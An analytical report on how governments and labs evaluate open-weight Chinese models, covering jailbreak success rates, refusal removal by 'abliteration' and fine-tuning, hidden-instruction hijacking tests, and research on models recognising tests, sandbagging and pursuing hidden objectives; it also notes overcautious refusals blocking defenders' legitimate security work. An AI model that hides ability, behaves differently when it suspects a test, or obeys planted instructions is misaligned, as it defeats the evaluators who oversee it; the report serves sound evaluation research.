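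How often a model refuses direct requests is weak evidence of how it will behave under attack. In Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine's *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and with up to 99.4% under attack.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in GLM-5.3. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, the released version refused plain requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, but two ways of getting around its safeguards succeeded 64% and 92% of the time. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* adds that the two rates come from different test conditions, and that Anthropic's Claude, with its safeguards on, carried out none of the harmful tasks under the same conditions. Anthropic sells a competing product and chose the tests,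 so independent replication would make the comparison more convincing.

American models have weaknesses of this kind too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked across many kinds of request. xAI and Google can at least fix such weaknesses after release.

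#### When a model refuses too much

The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve good or bad purposes. The Next Web reports that the model refused none of them. This fits CAISI's result on exploit development but seems to conflict with GLM-5.2's refusal of most malicious hacking requests. The likely explanation is that SaferAI's tasks tested ability, with no harmful purpose stated. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 refused none of the simulated network attacks, probably for the same reason.

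Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking benchmark on it. Such refusals hinder attackers, but they can also hinder people who defend networks, who need many of the same skills. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems after safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos doubts that such benefits outweigh the risk, because attackers can change their methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

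A refusal test should therefore include legitimate requests as well. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper presenting a new family of open models, does this in a set of 311 agent tasks. GLM-5.2 refused one of 57 legitimate requests, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash refused none. The table shows how often the models fully refused the malicious requests.

| Type of task | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
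|---|---|---|---|
| 194 direct malicious requests | 71.6% | 69.6% | 58.8% |
| 40 tasks with hidden malicious instructions | 22.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

In the first row, GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests even when working as an agent with tools, so tool use alone doesn't stop it from refusing. Its lack of refusals on CAISI's exploit tasks is more likely due to their neutral wording.

In the second row, GLM-5.2 refused only nine of the 40 tasks with hidden instructions, while no public attack hijacked it in CAISI's test. Both results can be true, because an agent that doesn't refuse may still ignore the hidden text and finish its user's task, or start on the attacker's task and fail. The paper's own model fully refused only 2.5% of these tasks, yet it stayed below the level of usable help in 37.5%. The two tests also used different attacks, so GLM-5.2's 22.5% refusal rate doesn't imply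 a hijacking rate of 77.5%. Even so, the low refusal rate is a reason not to treat CAISI's result as proof that GLM-5.2 is safe to connect to a company's email.

### American models with filters, open-weight models without

CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus as the public gets them, including any filters their developers had set up for subjects such as hacking. It tested GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models without added filters, as they would run if someone downloaded the weights and changed nothing. All the models kept the refusals trained into their weights.

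CAISI's results therefore compare a complete American service with a Chinese model on its own. If the American service blocks a biology question that GLM-5.2 answers, the reason may be better training, a filter, or both. CAISI can't conclude from that difference that Z.ai trained its model less carefully.

The comparison is still fair for judging misuse, since an attacker who runs GLM-5.2 privately has no reason to add a filter. CAISI's result may even overstate the model's safety, because the attacker can also remove its refusals.

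Hijacking is different because the person running the agent wants protection. A company that hosts GLM-5.2 can add a filter for hidden instructions, limit which tools the agent can use, or require a person's approval before the agent sends anything. Tests of the bare model show how much protection the company would have to add, but they don't show how secure the finished product would be.

| Situation | Does CAISI's set-up match it? |
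|---|---|
| An attacker runs the downloaded weights | Yes, unless the attacker also removes the refusals |
| A company hosts the model and adds no protection | Yes |
| A company hosts the model and adds its own filters | No; the model may be safer in use than in the test |
| A customer uses Z.ai's own service | Not necessarily; Z.ai may apply filters |
| A customer uses another company's hosted copy | It depends on that company's filters |
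| A customer uses the public version of an American model | Yes |

CAISI could separate the effects of training from those of filters by running the same requests on the American models with their filters off. It already had unfiltered versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which it used to measure capability. It could also put the same filter in front of every model. Mistral has released a small open-weight filter model that checks text and images against written rules, according to The Next Web.

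The DeepSeek evaluation offered another way to separate a model's own resistance to jailbreaks from the effect of a company's filters, because its four American models included the open-weight gpt-oss. A separate result for gpt-oss would show whether an American model also resisted jailbreaks without those filters, but NIST's announcement gives one combined figure of 8% for the American models. If TechRepublic's range of 5 to 12% includes gpt-oss, and CAISI ran it without filters, then filters can't explain most of DeepSeek's much worse result.

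The GLM-5.2 report can also mislead readers because CAISI switched the American models' filters off to measure hacking ability and on to test safeguards. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench with its filters off, a version that ordinary users can't get. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, but anyone can run it. The weaker Chinese model could therefore be more useful to an attacker who can't get past GPT-5.5's filters.

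### Political content and the language of the question

CAISI also tests whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's account of events. The results don't show whether a model will write malicious code or obey a hidden instruction, so they should be kept separate from the security findings. They matter most to people who use a model for news, education or research.

CAISI wrote its own test for this because, as Tom's Hardware notes, no standard one existed. The DeepSeek version had 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, which the models answered in their own words. Cybernews reports that some questions were directly about events such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, some raised a sensitive subject indirectly, and others were about particular people.

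CAISI calls the result a "CCP alignment score", which is the percentage of party talking points that a model's answer agrees with, averaged across questions. For example, if one answer agrees with one of four talking points (25%) and another agrees with none of five (0%), the score for the two questions is 12.5%.

Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and it was minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic. A score of 26% could come from many answers that each repeat one talking point or from fewer answers that repeat several, so it doesn't mean that about a quarter of the model's Chinese answers were propaganda. The score may also miss censorship by refusal, since a model that declines to discuss a subject might not agree with any talking points.

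Testing Kimi K2 Thinking only in English would have revealed little censorship, but its Chinese score was close to that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested by then. According to Cybernews, the full report found that DeepSeek's models, by contrast, followed party narratives in both English and Chinese, and that the censorship was part of the models themselves. CAISI could establish the latter because it ran the weights itself, without DeepSeek's filters.

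NIST also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American reference models. The American models must have repeated some too, perhaps because the same claims appear in the text that all developers collect for training. A score above zero doesn't prove that a developer censored a model on purpose, but a large difference between languages is harder to explain by chance.

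CAISI warns that these scores for DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking aren't directly comparable, because it added questions and talking points between the two reports. It reran R1 and R1-0528 on the larger set, and only those newer scores can be compared with Kimi's 26%.

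## What access to the weights adds

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can train the model further, or record and change the numbers it computes while it runs. Attackers can use further training to get more help from a model, so testers can do the same to learn how dangerous an altered copy would be. Testers can also study the model's internal computations for signs of behaviour that prompts don't reveal. Usually, though, they only send the model prompts and study its replies, which they could also do through an API.

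### Why prompt tests give only a lower bound

If the best jailbreak makes a model comply with 10% of malicious requests, a determined user can get at least that much help from it. Jailbreak testing doesn't show how much more the user could get by changing the weights. CAISI describes its own results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound because they measure misuse "through prompting alone".

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), criticises developers' tests on the same grounds. Developers of open-weight models usually estimate the danger by counting how often the released version refuses unsafe prompts, but attackers can use a modified version. The paper describes two changes that a worst-case estimate has to allow for. An attacker could train the model to stop refusing, which exposes abilities it already has, or train it in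 a dangerous field such as hacking, which can give it abilities it lacked.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI carried out such a study before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could give the finished model a lot of extra training. The researchers then took the attacker's role and trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, with the same software that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

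The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. One copy, trained to stop refusing, declined almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. They trained other copies to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and in hacking. The hacking practice tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, security puzzles in which the player has to break into a program to find a hidden piece of text.

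They compared the trained copies with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's o3, a closed model. They used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get from o3 through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful question into harmless parts. The table shows the biology results.

| Test | What it covers | Trained gpt-oss against o3 | Trained gpt-oss against the Chinese models |
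|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Practical knowledge that people rarely write down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Mistakes in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Experiments that have gone wrong | Worse | Better than all three, as was gpt-oss before the extra training |

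Refusals can make a model look much less capable than it is. The released gpt-oss scored zero on the Gryphon test because it declined to answer, but after the extra training it scored above the human experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains in biology partly to the loss of refusals and partly to new ability. They also tested a copy that had lost only its refusals, so readers can separate the two causes. The model was still worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, even after training on data made for that purpose.

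The researchers also tried to raise the scores by having several copies of the model answer each question and taking the most common answer, but this didn't help. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data in the first stage of gpt-oss's training, so they checked whether this had weakened the model. It did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data hadn't been cut in this way. An outside tester therefore shouldn't assume that a model is safe in biology just because its developer says it filtered the training data.

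For hacking, the researchers trained on puzzles at school and university level and kept the professional ones for the final test. They added five simulated networks, four of them easy. The trained model did worse than o3 here too, which OpenAI had already judged to be below the level it calls "High". In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b didn't reach "High" in either field.

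The group was part of the company that wanted to release the model, and its finding contributed to the decision to do so. But the study assumed an attacker with a large budget and some of the best training software in the world, so a low result is stronger evidence than it would be from a weaker attempt.

#### Using the design on a foreign model

A government tester could copy this design with any open-weight model, but some parts would be hard to reproduce. OpenAI's engineers knew how they had trained gpt-oss and used software built for models like it. An institute working on GLM-5.2 would have neither advantage. If its extra training failed to improve the model, that might be because the institute lacked skill, and a foreign military or rival developer might do better.

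Wallace and colleagues also gave the Chinese models in the study no extra training, and they acknowledge that they therefore underestimated those models' worst-case capabilities. This was reasonable for OpenAI, which wanted to know whether gpt-oss would add much to the danger from models already in circulation. Comparing a specially trained gpt-oss with rivals that lacked such training overstates the added danger. But a government can't use the same figures to judge what DeepSeek's model could do in the wrong hands.

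To measure how much danger a new foreign model adds, the tester should give the same extra training to the best open-weight model that was already available. Otherwise the result could reflect what that training would do for any good model.

### Anthropic's refusal-removed copy of GLM-5.3

Removing refusals is much cheaper than training a model in a new field. When Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September 2026, its researchers used a technique called "abliteration" to make a copy that no longer declines requests. According to *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, the researchers had no earlier experience with the technique, and the computing cost about $4,400, enough to rent one specialised chip for 2,200 hours at $2 an hour. The attacker in OpenAI's study had more than 200 times as much to spend.

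News reports give slightly different figures for how well it worked, but in all of them the altered model refused few harmful requests. Kumari writes that the refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 3% and 2% on two of the three sets of harmful requests Anthropic used. Tom's Hardware gives a refusal rate of 6% for the altered GLM-5.3, and 14% for an altered copy of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash. The figures for GLM-5.3 would be consistent if 6% were the average across all three sets, which would put the third at about 13%, but neither article says so.

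Fasano and colleagues report that, in simulated attacks, people could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The 100% figure apparently comes from the altered copy of the model, since Kumari writes that it engaged with the harmful task in every case tested, while the two prompt-based methods succeeded less often. Kumari also describes a screenshot in which the altered model recognised the risks of an instruction and then followed it. So a model may have lost its safeguards even if it still explains why a request is dangerous.

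Anthropic found that the altered copy kept broadly similar ability in general science. This makes it likely that the copy could still hack well, but it doesn't measure hacking ability directly. Removing refusals can damage a model, and performance might drop more on long agent tasks than on short science questions. "Engaged" also means only that the model tried. The most useful addition would be an ExploitBench score for the altered copy alongside the original's.

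Claude had no equivalent test, because the public can't download Claude's weights. When Anthropic reports that none of its attacks succeeded against Claude, it is comparing a model that anyone can alter with one that only Anthropic can alter. That difference affects the danger to the public, but the result doesn't show that Anthropic's safety training would survive similar changes to Claude's weights.

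#### Who would use such a copy

Attackers can use a model that someone else has altered instead of spending the $4,400. Kumari reports that several developers published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch. Tom's Hardware adds that such versions are common on Hugging Face and that people mostly make them to simulate attacks on their own systems. Anyone who found one could avoid the refusals that testers measure.

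Running the copy is a larger obstacle. Tom's Hardware notes that GLM-5.3 needs an enormous amount of computing power to work at a useful speed. A criminal's laptop can't supply that, but a state or a well-funded gang could, and people can rent the hardware. Smaller models such as GLM-5.3 Flash are easier to run, so testers should also examine a copy of Flash with its refusals removed.

Testers can also download an altered copy that someone else has made public, which saves the work of making one, but they won't know exactly what its maker changed. They should run ordinary capability tests on both the original and the altered copy, since a clumsy alteration can make a model less capable and so make the worst case look milder than it is.

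### Cost, skill and the danger of the copy itself

A large model needs far more hardware for training than for answering questions. In FP8 format, GLM-5.1's 744 billion weights fit on six Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Common methods of training every weight in a model need about 16 bytes per weight, because the computer also has to store a running record of how to adjust each one:

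744 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 11,900 gigabytes

That would fill 85 such chips. Engineers can avoid most of this memory use by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the rest unchanged. Removing refusals needn't be expensive, as Anthropic's bill for GLM-5.3 shows. Teaching a model to hack better would cost far more, mainly because it takes many long practice runs. It also takes people who understand both hacking and how to train large models, and government institutes have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

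The tester also ends up with a dangerous model. OpenAI kept its trained copies of gpt-oss inside the company. Anyone who stole one would have had the benefit of OpenAI's training without paying for it. Wallace and colleagues published only an outline of their procedure, and judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the harm the outline could do.

The danger of making a modified copy of a model depends on whether similar copies already exist. If refusal-removed copies of GLM-5.3 are on a public website, one more on a locked government server adds very little danger. But a copy trained to be better at making biological weapons may be the only one in the world, and creating it could do more harm than the evaluation prevents. An institute can reasonably make refusal-removed copies routinely and train models in dangerous fields only in a few cases, on isolated computers, with a plan to delete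 the weights afterwards.

### Reading a model's internal activity

The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Someone who has the weights can look inside the model for differences that may never appear in its answers to a tester's questions.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents the text so far as a list of numbers, usually several thousand, called activations. Activations change with every new word, unlike weights, which stay fixed. Researchers have found that many concepts, such as whether a statement is true or which language a text is in, correspond to recognisable patterns in the activations.

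A probe is a small program that learns to detect one such pattern. To build one, a researcher collects texts that involve the concept and texts that don't, runs them through the model, and records the activations. The probe then learns how much weight to give each number. In the simplest kind, the probability that the concept is present is:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights the probe has learned, and *b* is a constant that shifts the result up or down. To calculate *w · h*, the computer multiplies each activation by its matching weight and adds the products. The function σ turns the total into a probability, as it does in CAISI's method for combining test scores.

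A probe may detect something other than what researchers intended. If all the examples of lying in its training set are short and all the honest ones are long, it may learn to detect length. Researchers therefore test it on different kinds of text from those in its training set. Even a good probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

Researchers test that by steering, which means changing the activations while the model is running. If *v* is the pattern for a concept, they replace the activations *h* with:

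h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. If the model's answers change in the expected way, the pattern probably affects its behaviour. If α is too large, the model starts to write nonsense, so researchers have to check that a change in behaviour isn't just caused by damage to the model.

#### Comparing two models from the inside

A researcher can also run the same texts through two models and look for internal patterns that only one of them has, a method called model diffing. It doesn't require a prior guess about what is wrong, which is useful when the developer has explained very little about the model. The comparison is easiest when one model was developed from the other. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have the same base model, and Z.ai published the weights of both, so any internal difference between them should come from post-training.

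Models from different developers organise their activations differently. To compare them, Jiralerspong and Bricken, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), trained a kind of shared dictionary that expresses both models' activations in terms of common patterns and reserves some entries for patterns that belong to only one model. They applied the method to small open-weight models from China and the United States. Without specifying in advance what to look for, they found a pattern tied to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and in a small DeepSeek model built on it. They also found a pattern for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

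The first of these supports CAISI's conclusion, based on the models' answers to questions, that the censorship in DeepSeek's models is in the weights themselves. Looking inside the models also showed where in them the censorship is located, and provided a method that could in principle find a bias nobody had thought to ask about. This approach has not yet revealed a serious danger in a major Chinese model that ordinary tests had missed. The models in this study were also small, with 8 to 20 billion weights, and the method produces a long list of differences that people have to interpret.

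### Whether a model recognises a test

A model that can tell when someone is testing it might behave better than usual. Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025). The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect record gives 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

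Those questions could have prompted the models to consider something they would otherwise have ignored. A researcher with the weights can examine the model's activations instead of asking. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and the probes could separate test prompts from real ones. The probes also correctly identified existing safety tests as tests, which suggests that those tests look artificial to the model.

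This doesn't prove that the model behaves differently in tests, because a probe may be responding to the tidy format that test prompts often share. Steering gives better evidence. Hua, Qin and colleagues, in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), trained an open-weight model from Nvidia to write code in a particular style when it believed it was in a test. They then used steering to weaken the model's belief that it was being tested, and it went back to the style it used elsewhere, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. They had taken the steering pattern from the model before this training, so they didn't need to know how the training had changed it.

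The researchers had planted the behaviour, and it was harmless. A natural tendency could be weaker or depend on several patterns at once. Someone testing a foreign model could still use the technique as a check, by running a safeguard test with and without steering. If the model refused much less often when steered not to treat the prompts as a test, the original result would be too favourable. The tester would also need to try random changes of the same size, because any large disturbance can make a model refuse less.

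CAISI's hijacking test takes place in a simulated office full of invented emails, so a model might recognize that it is being tested. Neither CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 nor the joint assessment of Kimi K3 mentions checking for this.

### Detecting deliberate underperformance

Researchers call it sandbagging when a model hides some of its ability on a test. A developer could train a model to do this on certain tests, or the model might learn to do it without anyone intending it. Like poor elicitation, sandbagging would produce a low score that understates the danger.

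AISI has tested how well auditors can catch sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues divided researchers into two teams. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform under certain conditions. The other team had to identify which models had been trained this way, and could study the models' answers, examine their activations or train them further.

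The second team couldn't reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Studying the answers failed when a model imitated a weaker one well, because its mistakes looked natural. Further training worked much better, consistently restoring sandbagging models to full performance with a single correct demonstration of the task.

But further training sometimes improved the honest models too. An honest model may learn from the demonstration what kind of answer the test expects. A tester who accused every model that improved would therefore wrongly accuse some honest ones.

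False alarms matter more when real cases are rare. Suppose that 10 of 200 models underperform on purpose, and that a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the others. It would flag eight models correctly and 19 wrongly, so fewer than a third of the flagged models would be underperforming on purpose. For a government institute, wrongly accusing a foreign company in public could be a serious mistake.

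The tester may not need to claim that the model was sandbagging. If the purpose is to find out how dangerous the model could be, the relevant score is the one after further training, whatever caused the earlier, lower score. AISI's researchers recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, and a tester with downloaded weights can do the same.

Evaluators should also check for ordinary faults before suspecting a model of scoring low on purpose. GLM-5.3's very low first score at Japan's institute could have looked deliberate, but correcting the set-up raised it.

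### Is access from outside enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send prompts and read replies will miss important problems. With the weights, they wrote, auditors can search for attacks more efficiently, study how a model reaches its answers, and train it further to expose hidden abilities. Their argument was about what access developers should give auditors. Once a model's weights are published, auditors already have them and must decide whether the extra methods are worth the effort.

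The best evidence that access to the weights helps evaluators has come from further training. With prompts alone, gpt-oss would have scored zero on the Gryphon test. Further training that cost a few thousand dollars removed nearly all of GLM-5.3's refusals. Asking the released models ordinary questions, however many, would not have measured either risk.

The evidence for internal analysis is more mixed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to please the automated graders used in its training, including by exploiting their errors. They then asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, and the one limited to an API failed. This fits Casper and colleagues' argument. But only four teams took part, and the successful ones also searched the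 training data, which a tester of a Chinese model almost never has. That tester's position is closer to that of the auditors in AISI's game, who had the weights and still couldn't reliably spot the sandbagging models.

Ordinary methods have also found a lot. Irregular discovered by reading transcripts that GLM-5.3 had used memorised code, and Japan's institute found from its own records that its set-up was faulty. An institute with one month and a small staff would probably learn more from reading transcripts carefully and testing a copy of the model with refusals removed than from training probes.

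### How governments have used the weights

CAISI ran GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers, with H200 chips and the newer B200 and B300, so it had what it needed to modify the model or study its activations. But the report's appendix states that CAISI kept every model's built-in safeguards active and tested no version with them removed. It describes no further training or study of activations. CAISI used the weights mainly to run the model privately and without Z.ai's filters.

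GLM-5.2 already attempted exploit development without refusing, so removing its refusals would probably have changed its hacking score very little. For the openly malicious requests and biology questions that it did refuse, CAISI's figures apply only to the unmodified model, and the report doesn't estimate how modifying it would change them.

The published reports that followed don't appear to have closed this gap. UK AISI / CAISI published their Kimi K3 results before the weights were due, and their page, as updated on 12 August, still doesn't describe an altered copy. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out after the weights did. According to Kumari, it measured hacking ability and placed the model about four months behind the best American ones. Kumari doesn't mention a version with refusals removed. Anthropic published tests of such a version within two weeks.

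| Use of the weights | What it can show | CAISI on GLM-5.2 | UK AISI / CAISI on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosting | How a fixed version behaves without the developer's filters | Yes | No; tested as a hosted model |
| Refusal-removed version | What the model does for a user who alters it | No, as CAISI states | None mentioned |
| Training in a dangerous field | What a well-funded attacker could make of it | None mentioned | None mentioned |
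| Probes, steering or version comparison | Test recognition, hidden biases, effects of post-training | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Governments may be doing more than they publish. UK AISI says some of its Model Transparency team's work depends on open weights, and the House Homeland Security Committee attached a classified annex to its report on Chinese models. An institute could also have good reasons not to disclose tests of a copy with refusals removed, especially in biology, where the results might help an attacker choose a model.

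That reason is weaker for hacking once altered copies of the model are on public websites. An institute that already tests a downloaded model could run the same tests on an altered copy with little extra preparation, and publish the two scores side by side.

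## What the tester cannot know about training and intended safeguards

Testers can measure and even alter a downloaded model, but they usually have to guess what its developer trained it on and meant it to refuse. A good system card includes some of this information. OpenAI's card for gpt-oss, which is also an open-weight model, is a fair standard for comparison, although it dates from August 2025.

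The card describes the training text only in broad terms, as trillions of tokens that focused on science, programming and general knowledge and ended in June 2024. According to the card, OpenAI filtered out some dangerous biology and trained the models to refuse certain kinds of request and to put a host's instructions above a user's. The card also reports that gpt-oss follows this order of priority less reliably than OpenAI's closed model o4-mini and gets more facts wrong. The table shows how much of this a tester could work out without the card.

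| What the card covers | Can a tester work it out from the weights? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| The model's design and text format | Yes | The configuration files and chat template describe them |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Yes | The tester can run new ones |
| The date the training text ends | Partly | The tester can ask about dated events, but knowledge fades gradually |
| Sources of the training text | Mostly not | A recited passage shows that the text was there; failure to recite it shows nothing |
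| What the developer filtered out | No | A model may know little about a subject for other reasons |
| Intended refusals | Partly | Refusals form a pattern, but a gap in it may be deliberate or accidental |
| Filters and monitoring around the service | No | They run on the host's computers |
| Failures the developer knows about | Partly | The tester may find them again, but can't tell whether the developer tried to fix them |

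American disclosure is incomplete too, since even this card wouldn't let an outsider search the training text for benchmark questions.

### What Chinese developers publish

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published more about its training methods than OpenAI or Anthropic has about their leading closed models. Its paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), was peer reviewed at Nature, which is rare for a major language model. It describes how DeepSeek rewarded correct answers during training and reports that a later stage used about 800,000 written examples.

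Guo, Yang and colleagues rate R1's weights alone as moderately safe, about level with a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and say that the filters on DeepSeek's service make the model safer. The service uses a keyword list to flag risky conversations, which a second model then reviews. The paper's supplement includes the instructions for that review, so a tester can read some of the rules DeepSeek applies. The researchers also warn that jailbreaks can get dangerous content out of R1 and that further training can undo its protections. DeepSeek had therefore acknowledged R1's weakness to jailbreaks before NIST reported that weakness in R1-0528.

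Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2, published in July 2025, states that the model was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens of text and explains how the company generated practice tasks for using tools. It also has a short section on attacks that Moonshot tried on K2 and rival models.

Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* gives detailed settings for each benchmark, which can help testers explain their own results. For ExploitBench, Z.ai ran each task in three revisions and counted every capability the model achieved in any of them, which may be why its score for GLM-5.2 was higher than CAISI's first score. Z.ai's table lists Kimi K3 at 32.2%, close to the 32% that UK AISI and CAISI reported in their joint assessment, so the two institutes may have counted capabilities the same way as Z.ai.

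The page gives much less detail about safety. It doesn't describe the training text or list what GLM-5.3 should refuse. It also doesn't report what Z.ai's partners found during the two-week safety review, or what Z.ai changed as a result. A tester who downloads the weights knows that a review took place but can't tell whether it made the model safer.

None of these documents identifies the training text precisely enough for anyone to search it, and none reports how much the models would actually help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

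### Why a model might not refuse to write exploits

GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks CAISI gave it. Z.ai may have wanted the model to do this work, or may have tried to prevent it and failed. Z.ai may also have expected whoever hosts the model to block such requests, or relied on a licence or checks on who gets access.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What is known about Z.ai's models |
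|---|---|---|
| Design choice | Documents that present exploit-writing as a supported use; the same behaviour across wordings and languages | Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks and promotes it to defenders |
| Training failure | A published rule against it; refusals that come and go with small changes in wording | No such rule on the GLM-5.3 page |
| Filter left to the host | Z.ai's service blocks requests that the downloaded copy accepts | CAISI didn't use Z.ai's service, so its results can't show this |
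| Restricted access or licence | Terms that forbid the use; identity checks before access | Z.ai limited early access to GLM-5.3 to selected security partners |

The first explanation has the most support. Axios reported that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai also offers to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for flaws, and claims that its models have found more than 2,400. A company offering that service has little reason to train its model to refuse exploit work. But this evidence is about GLM-5.3, and CAISI tested the model before it.

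Z.ai calls the hacking ability "emergent" on its page, but it may still have trained the model for it. A company can train for a skill and be surprised by how quickly it grows.

Testers could learn more by sending the same task with no stated purpose, with a claim that the user owns the software, and with a statement that the user wants to attack a hospital. If GLM-5.2 refused only the hospital version in every language, Z.ai probably trained it to consider the purpose. Erratic refusals would suggest a failure in training. They could then send a few publicly known, patched flaws to Z.ai's own service to check for a filter.

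Z.ai's early restrictions on access to GLM-5.3 ended when it released the weights, and the company acknowledged that it couldn't control how people would modify or use the model after that. A licence can still deter companies that worry about legal action, but not criminals.

An estimate of what an attacker could do today is the same under all four explanations, because the downloaded model writes the exploit in each case. The explanation matters to companies that host the model, because they need to know whether Z.ai expected them to supply a filter. It also matters to anyone who accuses Z.ai of carelessness, because a deliberate choice calls for different criticism than a mistake.

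### Where a model came from

A model's provenance includes any earlier model it was built on and any model whose answers were used to train it. Testers can often identify the earlier model from the files, but they can rarely prove that another model's answers were used in training.

A government programme partly funded Rakuten AI 3.0, which launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the model's configuration files showed it was built on DeepSeek V3. Configuration files name a model's architecture and give details such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size, because a computer needs this information to load the weights. Developers who rename a model often leave these files unchanged.

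Matching files are strong evidence that one model was built from another's weights, but they don't prove it. Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses DeepSeek V3's design, and its configuration file names that design, yet Moonshot trained K2 from scratch. The tester can check for copying by comparing the two models' weights. Models trained separately would have very different weights, whereas a copy with some extra training stays close to the original.

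Finding the original model also saves work. A tester who knows that a Japanese or American product began as a Chinese model can start with the weaknesses already found in that model, then check which remain after the extra training. Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, built its own model on Kimi K2.5, so a test of Kimi K2.5 is relevant to Anysphere's customers.

#### The distillation advisory

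Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers often use it to make a smaller version of their own model, but OpenAI, Anthropic and others forbid customers from distilling their models into competing ones. In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of doing this on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), says that the companies took billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

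The advisory is more specific than earlier accusations. It says that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that by mid-2026 Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' step-by-step reasoning. According to the agencies, the companies used resellers known as "transfer stations" to hide their origin and spread their requests across pools of paid accounts.

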